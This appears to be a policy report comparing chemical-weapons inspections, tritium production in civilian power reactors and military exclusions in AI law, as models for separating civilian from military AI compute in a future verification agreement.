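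Between April 1997 and June 2014, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. These covered over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration, interview staff and can take samples. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, explains that inspectors mostly rely on risk assessment and spot checks because the chemical industry is too varied for the kind of accounting that nuclear inspectors do. They do, however, account systematically for weapons awaiting destruction.

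### The permitted military purposes

Under the Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Trapp calls this the "General Purpose Criterion" and notes that it also covers chemicals nobody has invented yet.

The permitted purposes allow armed forces to use toxic chemicals for protection, such as testing gas masks and antidotes, and for military purposes that do not depend on poisoning people, such as fuelling rockets.

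The Convention also limits each state to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous substances, including nerve agents such as sarin, for all permitted purposes. The state must declare the facilities that make them and open those facilities to inspection. These rules apply to an army laboratory that makes nerve agent to test protective suits. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA template, by contrast, sets no limit on submarine fuel and requires no inspections of it while safeguards are suspended. One tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, but Cold War stockpiles ran to tens of thousands of tonnes.

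### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections cover declared sites. If one party suspects another of hiding something elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection of any location in that country, including military bases. The inspected state has no right under the Convention to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, meaning at least 31 states, vote against it.

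Under the Convention's verification annex, which FAS hosts, the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at an airport or other point of entry. If the state considers the requested perimeter too wide, it can propose another and negotiate. In the meantime, it must monitor vehicles leaving the site. It must let the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they enter the country, and they then have up to 84 hours to work.

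The host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the annex lists methods for doing so. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit laboratory tests to whether listed chemicals are present, which conceals everything else in a sample. In a large complex, they can ask the inspectors to choose a given number of buildings at random. As in nuclear safeguards, a host that withholds full access has to try to settle the question of compliance in another way.

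Suppose inspectors suspect that a bunker at an air base contains chemical bombs, but the host says it contains secret missiles. The host could cover the missiles and let one inspector take wipe samples from the floor and the covered objects. A test limited to banned agents and their breakdown products could address the suspicion without revealing anything about the missiles.

The notice period gives a guilty state several days to clean up, but chemical residues are difficult to remove completely, and monitoring the exits makes it harder to take bombs away. A bigger weakness is that the American law implementing the Convention, passed in 1998, allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the Convention contains no such exception. If the United States used this power, it would bring back the national security exclusion it has in nuclear safeguards.

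### Why no state has requested one

No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although states have practised them. The OPCW recorded the end of a trial inspection in the United States in August 2001. In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described such a request as "uncharted territory", even after years of chemical attacks in Syria.

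Syria shows the weakness of inspections that mainly check declarations. By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the weapons Syria had declared, yet President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). After Assad's fall, the new government let inspectors return. In 2026 they confirmed that the government had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

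Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute the disuse of challenge inspections to politics, because states do not request them when a great power protects the suspect. This fits Syria, which had Russia's support, but explains the Iranian case less well. Other reasons are also plausible. An accuser may have to reveal what its intelligence services know. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent, and it might request an inspection of the accuser's own bases in return.

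The current dispute over Sudan has followed the same pattern so far. In July 2026 the United States demanded immediate inspections, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). In September the Washington Post reported on documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites for making and testing them, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Sudan denies using chemical weapons. By late November some parties had asked Sudan for clarification, which is a milder procedure under the Convention than a challenge inspection, and the OPCW had offered technical help, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A challenge inspection would be dangerous during a civil war, so Sudan is an imperfect test of whether states are willing to request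 one.

The right might still deter cheating, because a state planning a secret arsenal cannot rule out a request. But the threat has probably weakened, because no state has requested an inspection under it in almost 30 years. The OPCW's finances weaken it further. In November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because of unpaid American contributions, and planned to pause operational activities in December, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

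### What each arrangement needed

| | Trilateral Initiative | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to allow access | The state no longer needed the material for defence | The state had given up the weapons |
| Obligations | Each state would choose what to submit | The same for every party |
| What inspectors learn about secret items | Pass or fail on agreed attributes | Whether banned chemicals are present |
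| Preparation | Six years of joint work and two American prototypes | Over a decade of negotiation, then trial inspections and a network of accredited laboratories |
| Use | None | Thousands of routine inspections, no challenge inspections |

In both cases, inspectors have only a narrow question to answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a complete ban, so any chemical bomb is a violation and inspectors do not need to know how many other weapons a base has. Under the Trilateral Initiative, inspectors have to confirm only the contents of the containers a state submits as surplus plutonium, and the rest of the arsenal stays outside the agreement. A treaty that capped a state's total military holdings would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to count what is at secret sites and look for more elsewhere.

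Equal duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention made access easier to accept, because a government that opened its bases could demand the same of its rivals. The Trilateral Initiative had no such fixed formula, and the two sides' different plans for their pits became an obstacle. But formal equality is not enough by itself, because a state with powerful friends has less reason to expect a challenge inspection, even though Syria and the United States have the same obligations under the Convention.

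Preparation took years even with political support. The Trilateral Initiative involved 98 joint events, according to the conference abstract *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), and did little work on uranium. Most of the plutonium technology was ready only after the governments that had wanted it had left office.

### Whether inspections leak secrets

Governments have good reason to worry that inspectors will learn too much. The trilateral working group reviewed the available ways to measure plutonium and found that every one could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. Managed access has a similar weakness, because a skilled observer can learn from the size of a covered object, the layout of a building or the way staff behave.

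The demonstration in August 2000 is the best evidence that technical protection can work, since it used a real weapon component and foreign observers were present. But the United States controlled the building and had made the equipment, and the claim that nothing leaked comes from the team that ran the demonstration. It was also a single event, and it does not show what would happen if an intelligence service had years to look for faults in a machine or could plant something in one before delivery.

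Britain tested managed access at its warhead plant in May 2002, in a mock inspection of the area where staff assemble and dismantle warheads. Officials concluded that properly managed visits could give people without security clearance some access. They also reported considerable disruption and security implications, and wanted more work on how much inspectors could safely see. The result supports occasional, carefully prepared visits more than frequent ones at short notice.

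Evidence from the Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to interpret. Governments have continued to accept routine inspections after thousands of them, which suggests that any leaks were tolerable. However, a host might never find out that a spy had learned something useful during an inspection. Most inspections also take place at sites that the host has declared and had time to prepare. No government has requested a challenge inspection, so managed access at an undeclared military base has been tested only in trials.

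Governments have sometimes accepted the risks of inspection when they wanted an agreement enough. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They learned much less than they would have from touring the assembly line, but enough to check for the banned missile. The Trilateral Initiative planned a similar method for plants that would turn weapon components into reactor fuel. Inspectors would monitor everything that crossed the perimeter and go inside about once a year, under managed access, to check for hidden stocks and undeclared exits.

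## Power reactors and data centres that serve both civilian and military users

Voluntary offers and India's separation plan both depend on governments being able to classify each facility as civilian or military, but some facilities serve both uses. Two American power reactors supply electricity to the public while making a gas for nuclear warheads, and governments run much of their AI work on chips and models owned by companies whose customers are mostly civilian.

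### How Watts Bar makes tritium

A few grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, greatly increase a warhead's explosive yield, according to *How Military Tritium Production in Civilian Reactors Can Further Non-proliferation Goals* (Loy, 2025). Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock shrinks by about 5.5 percent a year and a state that relies on it needs a steady supply.

The United States stopped making tritium at its Savannah River reactors in South Carolina in 1988. It considered building new military reactors or an accelerator but chose commercial power reactors. Since 2003 the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee has produced the tritium. The plant belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, and each of its two reactors generates about 1,100 megawatts for the grid.

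Senor (2026), in *Current Status and Future Plans for US Tritium Production*, explains the process. Reactors of this type normally contain rods of boron, which absorb surplus neutrons from fresh fuel. At Watts Bar, rods containing lithium take their place, and the neutrons they absorb make tritium:

lithium-6 + neutron → tritium + helium-4.

A metal layer inside each rod traps most of the tritium gas. Workers at the fuel factory insert up to 24 rods into a fresh fuel assembly. After about 18 months in the reactor, TVA removes the rods and ships them to Savannah River, where a plant extracts the tritium.

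Each rod yields 0.95 grams on average, and the government plans to make 1,920 grams per reactor in each cycle. That requires about 2,020 rods (1,920 ÷ 0.95), below the licensed limit of 2,496. Two reactors on 18-month cycles would make about 2,560 grams a year.

The military work affects the whole reactor. Lithium rods absorb more neutrons than boron rods, so the core needs uranium enriched to a higher level and more fresh fuel in each cycle. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, pays for the extra fuel. It also pays TVA a fee for each rod, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020).

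TVA must use American government uranium in any cycle that makes tritium, because the tritium goes into weapons. The fuel must be "unobligated", which means the United States has not promised a foreign supplier to use it only for peaceful purposes. The restriction covers all the fuel in the core, since the same chain reaction produces the electricity and the tritium.

### Why safeguards do not count tritium

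Safeguards account for uranium, plutonium and thorium. Tritium cannot sustain a chain reaction, and Loy writes that the IAEA classifies it as a by-product and takes no position on its production.

Loy also notes that Watts Bar is open to IAEA inspection under the American voluntary offer. If the agency selected the plant, inspectors would check the uranium and plutonium in the fuel, and those accounts would balance even with 2,000 lithium rods in the core. The voluntary-offer agreement does not prohibit military use, so producing tritium there would not violate it.

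The same activity at a safeguarded Indian reactor would break India's promise not to use listed facilities for any military purpose. Material accounting would still be a poor way to detect it, because no uranium or plutonium would be missing.

### The French plan and the dispute over mixed use

France announced a similar arrangement on 18 March 2024 at Civaux, a two-reactor power plant owned by the electricity company EDF. Operators would irradiate material containing lithium while generating as much electricity as before, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, would then extract the tritium at one of its sites.

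French officials had studied the idea of producing tritium for nuclear weapons in civilian reactors since the 1990s. France had previously used CEA reactors, and the first test assemblies were due to be loaded at Civaux during a refuelling in 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024). EDF (2024) describes the service as a backup to the state's existing means of production. It also says that electricity remains the plant's main purpose and that the two reactors stay under civil nuclear regulation.

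Critics object that such arrangements weaken the distinction between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Kucia (2002) described American regulators' decision to license tritium production in 2002 as breaking a taboo against using civilian reactors to supply weapons material. SRS Watch, which monitors the Savannah River Site, calls the recent increase in the rod limit part of a new arms race. It also warns that more tritium will leak into the reactors' cooling water and reach the environment.

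The American government presents the work as a military necessity. The NNSA reported record tritium extractions in fiscal years 2025 and 2026 and called the deliveries essential to deterrence.

Loy makes a different case for civilian tritium production. Watts Bar answers to a public regulator, and it replaced a secretive military reactor whose safety record was questionable. Closing military reactors also limits a state's ability to make new plutonium for weapons. A government cannot easily hide how much tritium a commercial plant produces.

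Senor's slides support the last point because they list the number of rods in every production cycle, which anyone can multiply by 0.95 grams to estimate the tritium output. However, this openness comes from American licensing and the government's choices. Another state could make tritium in a power reactor and publish nothing, and its neighbours could not assume that a plant supplying the grid had no role in weapons.

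### Where governments run their AI work

The US government runs its AI work on both its own machines and machines that belong to companies. The Energy Department's national laboratories have some of the largest publicly owned systems. Argonne, near Chicago, is getting two more, Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox with 10,000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Solstice would have as many chips as the larger exempt pool in the earlier example, which could reach 10^26 operations in about a month.

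The Energy Department's laboratories do both scientific and security work. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) says two new machines at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one of them being built through a public-private partnership, will serve science and national security. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, is getting systems called Mission and Vision, according to Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a computer is used for fusion power or warhead research just from knowing that the department owns it.

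The Pentagon also wants its own data centres. It has requested $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 for a programme called AI Arsenal (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). According to DefenseScoop, the money would pay to replace "scattered clusters" of chips with hardened data centres that meet the security standard for secret intelligence. A state could easily assign such buildings to the military side, because they would have one owner and one type of user.

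Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use classified regions of commercial clouds. Cloud companies run these regions but keep them physically separate from the ones that serve ordinary customers, and upgrading them is slow (Hoodline, 2026). In May 2026 the White House was seeking $9 billion for intelligence agencies' AI computing and redirecting another $800 million to get some capacity sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Part of the money would pay for the power and liquid cooling that Nvidia's newest chips need.

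The models come mostly from companies. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to bring AI systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others into its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). The National Security Agency (NSA) was still using a model from Anthropic that month, although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain threat. The White House allowed this as a way around a chip shortage.

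### How much AI compute governments own

Companies own most of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the private share of computing power in its dataset at about 80 percent in 2025 and the public share at about 15 percent, down from about 60 percent in 2019. The rest was in mixed ownership. The public share includes universities, so governments alone own less than 15 percent.

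The research group Epoch AI calculates that public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over that period and private capacity by 2.7. If both rates continued for another year, the public share would fall to about 11 percent in 2026. New government machines would have to be very large to reverse the trend. Epoch AI counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s, which makes Solstice equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. It estimates that OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

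These estimates are only a rough guide to how much compute governments can use. Secret military clusters may be missing, and the figures assign rented cloud capacity to the company that owns it. Epoch AI's newer data on chip ownership do not fill the gap because they have no government category. They show that five American technology companies held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Owners* puts American national laboratories under "Other". It also finds that companies own most "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support to serve national interests.

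Chinese military use of civilian compute is even harder to measure. Epoch AI's figures for China cover chips sold to companies based there, but do not show which of them work for the state or the armed forces. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, four of them national centres, which it accused of helping to build supercomputers for the military. This suggests that some Chinese machines serve both civilian and military users, but the accusation comes from a rival government and does not indicate how much of the machines' time goes to military work.

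### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified use by the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main terms.

The department can use the models only through a cloud service. OpenAI will not install them on equipment in the field, where they might control autonomous weapons. It also keeps control of the safety measures, including classifiers, programs that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the department, and OpenAI safety researchers also take part.

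The contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans. The NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

An officer might use the service to summarise repair records for transport aircraft, and an analyst might use it later the same day to compare possible targets. Both jobs could run on the same chips. Those chips might not belong to OpenAI or the department, since OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity from cloud companies. An inspector who knew who owned the chips and where they were would still not know which job was running.

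Training may take place outside the classified service. If OpenAI trained the model in an ordinary commercial data centre, a limit on large training runs could apply there even if an agreement exempted all military compute. But inspectors at that data centre would not learn how the department used the finished model. To enforce a rule about military uses, inspectors would need access to the classified service.

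OpenAI already has some of that access. It says its control of the cloud service lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its "red lines" on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. This is evidence that someone outside the armed forces can monitor work inside a classified system. But OpenAI is a paid supplier, its cleared staff answer to American secrecy rules, and other governments have no right to its findings. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke it, but a foreign rival would not learn from that what had happened.

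The contract's limits also depend partly on American policy. OpenAI says the limits will stay in force even if the government later relaxes its rules, because the contract refers to current laws and policies. The published clauses cite a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date but do not expressly state that later changes have no effect.

### Data centres on military and nuclear land

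The US government is also leasing land to companies for AI data centres. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to build one at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne to build another at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies will pay for the buildings and run them, according to the Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that in return for each lease, the Army gets a dedicated portion of the computing power for its AI weapons and decision-making systems.

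The Army hopes to have about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss in 2027 (The Texas Tribune (2026)). In the long term it wants campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and their own power supply, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, citing the Financial Times. In November 2026 it offered land at nine more bases for power plants and commercial data centres. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook (2026)) reports that the leases would last 25 years and that bids close on 18 January 2027. The plans conflict with proposals to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military sites.

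The Energy Department has similar projects on land once used for the nuclear weapons programme. In April 2025 it named 16 possible sites, including Los Alamos (Axios, 2025). It has since chosen Brookfield, an investment firm, to develop a $100 billion complex at a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky (ABC News, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, 2026). The data centre would use 1.8 gigawatts, and construction should finish in 2031.

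Another project is under way at Portsmouth, Ohio, where IAEA inspectors practised at a centrifuge plant in the 1980s. The U.S. Department of Energy is working there with the technology investor SoftBank and a local utility on 10 gigawatts of new generating capacity, according to its *Powering America's AI Future*. The department has also picked a contractor to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, where the government extracts the tritium produced at Watts Bar. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department has set aside private proposals for Oak Ridge for now to concentrate on Kentucky and Ohio.

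A data centre on federal land can serve mainly commercial customers, so inspectors can infer little about its use from its location. The location may, however, make the government less willing to admit them.

### Designation as a critical defence facility

The United States already has a way to label such data centres as defence facilities. *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Donald Trump issued on 23 May 2025, requires the energy secretary to start a process for designating AI data centres as "critical defense facilities". The designation applies to centres in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC, that are at Energy Department facilities or operate in coordination with them.

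Under the order, the secretary is to designate data centres only "where appropriate". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) describes the order more strongly, as a direction to designate them. The department does not appear to have announced any designations since.

Under the order, the power plants and lines that a designated data centre needs count as critical defence infrastructure. The order does not mention inspections or require the centre to stop serving commercial customers.

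But a designation could affect a later AI agreement. If that agreement had a national security exclusion like the American one in nuclear safeguards, the government could cite the designation as grounds for withholding the centre from inspection. In Epoch AI's data, a 300-megawatt data centre corresponds to about 150,000 recent Nvidia chips. At that ratio, the Paducah centre could hold about 900,000, so designating all of it could exclude far more compute than the military was using.

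This is avoidable because the order lets the secretary designate a data centre "in whole or in part". If the government used only one cluster at Paducah, the secretary could designate that cluster and leave the rest open to inspection.

### What a dividing line could follow

An agreement could distinguish civilian from military compute by the owner, the building, the chips or the workload (the job the chips are doing).

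| Basis for the line | Where it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Data centres that the Pentagon builds for itself | TVA is government-owned but supplies homes; the Fort Bliss centre will be privately run but supply the Army |
| Building | Sites with one type of user | A small military share could exempt a whole shared site |
| Chips | Physically separate clusters | An operator can reassign chips or move them |
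| Workload | Shared machines whose jobs a trusted party can see | Military users want to keep their jobs secret |

Ownership is the weakest basis for separating civilian from military compute, because governments increasingly get their compute from companies. Separation by building is easier to check, since inspectors can find a data centre and watch what enters and leaves. But a government could withhold an entire campus because of one military cluster, much as India's hub rule keeps inspectors out of civilian facilities near sensitive sites.

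Workload is the most precise basis for separating civilian from military use. The arrangement at Watts Bar comes close to using it, since the government pays for each lithium rod and the public can learn how many there are. Each rod has one purpose, and a regulator can count the rods without learning a warhead's design. But to tell whether a computing job is military, an inspector may have to see the data or the model, which the armed forces most want to hide.

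The most practical line between civilian and military compute is therefore one between physically separate groups of chips. Classified cloud regions already have separate hardware, so treating them as military would not require the armed forces to reorganise all their computing. The state could declare how many chips are in each region without revealing the jobs they run. Shared machines would remain on the civilian side and open to inspection. A state that wanted to keep a military job private would have to run it on a declared military cluster.

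The count would have to stay current. Suppose the first stage at Fort Bliss holds 50,000 chips, about what 100 megawatts could support at the same ratio, and the Army's share is 10,000. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, those 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. If a new contract gave the Army all 50,000, the time would fall to 58 days without any construction or movement of chips. Inspectors would have to learn of such a change within weeks, so the state would need to report reassignments as well as deliveries of new chips.

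## Military exclusions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products and their use, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights are binding rules that already separate military from civilian AI. Both do so by purpose, which makes the line precise but hard to check from outside. Neither requires a government to report what it classes as military.

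### What Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes

The AI Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and has separate duties for general-purpose models. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies equally to private contractors and armies.

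The exclusion also covers some systems that nobody sells in the EU. If a European defence ministry pays an American company to analyse satellite images on servers in Virginia, the Act would normally apply to the system because people in the EU use its output, but it does not apply if they use the output only for military, defence or national security purposes.

"Exclusively" means that a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act. But "in so far" lets the exclusion apply to one use of a product while its other uses remain covered. According to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*), a military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, and whoever does so must make sure that it complies. A civilian system that an army adopts is outside the Act for that use.

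### One system for a hospital and a defence ministry

Suppose a company trains a model and builds software on it that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It sells the software to a civilian hospital and to a defence ministry, which wants it for wounded soldiers. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company has to manage risks, document the system, design it for human oversight and register it in an EU database. The hospital has to keep the software's logs for at least six months and assign trained staff to oversee it.

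| What happens | Does the Act apply? | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the same software to both | Yes, except to the ministry's military use | The company and the hospital |
| It makes a separate version only for the ministry | Not to that version | Nobody |
| The army uses its own version to treat civilians after an earthquake | Yes, for the civilian use | The army, unless the software already complies |
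| The ministry adapts the hospital version to plan battlefield evacuations | Not to that use | Nobody for that use; the company still has duties for the civilian product |

The rule protects the hospital's patients well, because the company keeps its civilian duties even if it also sells to the ministry. However, nobody has to tell a regulator about the separate military version or the adapted one. After the earthquake, the regulator would depend on the army to recognise that the army's software had come under the Act.

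The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mentions AI systems but not the models underneath them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks. A company that offers such a model on the European market must do so even if a ministry is among its customers. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model sold only to armed forces. A literal reading of the exclusion would leave that model under the Act, but governments could reply that the EU has no power over national security.

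A ministry that trained a model for its own military use would not have to notify anyone, because the duties for general-purpose models apply to whoever puts a model on the market. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, a ministry with 10,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

### Security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention requires governments to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must also address the risks from private companies, but they have more choice about how.

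Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention treats national security and national defence differently. Under paragraph 2, a government "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though it can choose to. The paragraph also records an understanding that these activities will respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. Paragraph 4 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention and attaches no such condition.

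An intelligence agency that uses AI to search private messages would normally come under paragraph 2. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), any interference with human rights in such work needs a basis in law and, where the human rights treaties require it, must also be necessary and proportionate. An air-defence system that uses AI to identify incoming missiles would come under paragraph 4. International law still applies to it, but the convention adds no further obligations.

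The condition on national security also adds little new law, since it refers to duties governments already have under other treaties. Its main value is to stop governments from plausibly citing the exemption as permission to ignore those duties. A person whose messages the agency searched could still take a member state to the European Court of Human Rights.

The explanatory report applies the exemption to activities only "if and insofar" as they relate to national security. The convention still covers dual-use systems intended for other purposes, as well as ordinary police work. Much as under the AI Act, the hospital's use of the triage software is covered and the military use is not.

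The convention has two further gaps that matter for monitoring compute. First, it does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore seldom cover even a civilian training run. Second, governments need only report how they apply the convention to public authorities and private companies under Article 3(1), not which activities they have excluded on security grounds.

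### Why lawmakers left military AI out

The main legal reason for the exclusions is that the EU and the Council of Europe have limited competence over security and defence. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could not easily have regulated it. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, and the convention repeats that wording.

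This explains the exclusions well but would not justify them in a treaty on AI compute. Governments have the power to make agreements about their own armed forces, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so exempting military chips from a compute agreement would be a political choice.

Recital 24 also argues that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in military activities, particularly the use of lethal force. The laws of war restrict whom an army may attack, whether or not it uses AI, and many states must review new weapons for legality. In wartime, these rules are a reasonable substitute for the AI Act's product rules. But they are a poor substitute for monitoring compute, because they do not require a government to declare its data centres or tell other countries about a training run.

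Secrecy is another reason. The recital refers to the "operational needs" of national security work, and an enemy could learn what a targeting system does from a public entry. For law enforcement, migration and border control, the AI Act partly solves this problem by registering high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Military systems are more sensitive, and governments may not trust the EU with a list of them. Still, the non-public section shows that lawmakers can require registration without making the entries public.

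### Objections to the exclusions

While the EU was still drafting the Act, critics focused on the exclusion's unclear boundary. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether a company could use the exclusion for a system it had developed on its own initiative to sell to armed forces. It also asked whether "military" would cover peacekeeping and conflict prevention. In the final text, the exclusion applies regardless of the type of organisation, which settles the first question. The second remains open because the Act does not define military, defence or national security purposes.

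The lack of definitions lets governments and their suppliers make the first decision about whether the Act covers a system. A court could overrule them, but only if someone learned that the system existed and brought a case. India's separation plan also left classification to the government, but India had to publish the result.

The line between national security and public security is especially hard to draw. Suppose police want to use live facial recognition in a railway station to find a terrorism suspect. The AI Act bans this with some exceptions, and police using an exception normally need prior authorisation and have to notify regulators of each use. If the country's intelligence service uses the same software and cameras to find the same suspect, but describes the purpose as national security, it can claim the exclusion and does not have to notify anyone.

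The national security exclusion may also conflict with earlier court decisions. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute (IViR), describes it in the abstract as "contravening prior EU case law". In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applied when Britain made telecoms companies give bulk data to its intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. Article 2(3) is meant to exempt companies' AI work for that purpose from the Act. The full analysis on Verfassungsblog raises the possibility that a later ruling could bring the Act back into line with the case law, so a company doing security work cannot be certain that the exclusion will protect it.

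Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the convention, calling its national security provision a "blanket exemption". That is a fair description of the convention's own requirements, since governments don't have to apply any of them to security work, but it is slightly too strong overall because human rights duties remain.

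*Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), published by the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations (CINGO) before the convention's text was final, set out an alternative to excluding national security, based on the European Convention on Human Rights. The human rights convention lets governments restrict privacy for national security, but they have to justify the restriction, and a court can review it. Under the AI convention, a government can leave a national security activity out entirely without giving a reason.

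### Where both stand in late 2026

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The company with the triage software therefore does not yet have to meet those duties, even for the hospital. The amendment also added two bans and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

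The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs all three member ratifications. Even if enough countries ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027. Moldova, Canada and Israel said in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

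The EU's ratification has made the security exemption wider in practice. EU governments agreed in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) that only the EU should become a party and that it would implement the convention exclusively through EU law, mainly the AI Act. They also instructed the Commission to "refrain from discussing" national security AI at the meetings where parties will review the convention. France, for example, would not be a party itself, and the Commission would not answer questions about French intelligence agencies. If Britain ratified, it could choose to discuss its own security work at these meetings.

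### Exclusion without a list

A state with a voluntary-offer agreement gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, so the agency can treat everything else as outside the agreement. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is its database of high-risk systems, but a missing entry means much less because the system might be military, it might not be high-risk, or its maker might have broken the law. The database also lists systems, not chips, so nobody could use it to estimate a government's computing power.

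Changes from civilian to military use are also harder to track for AI than for nuclear material. Britain notifies the IAEA when it withdraws nuclear material from safeguards, and publishes the amounts. A European defence ministry can move a civilian AI system into military use as often as it likes without notifying anyone.

Excluding AI systems by purpose avoids a problem with India's hub rule, which can close a civilian plant to inspectors because of military work next door. Under the AI Act, software used in a hospital stays regulated even if armies also buy it. A similar rule for compute would exempt only the military jobs in a shared data centre, but it would require a way to identify those jobs.

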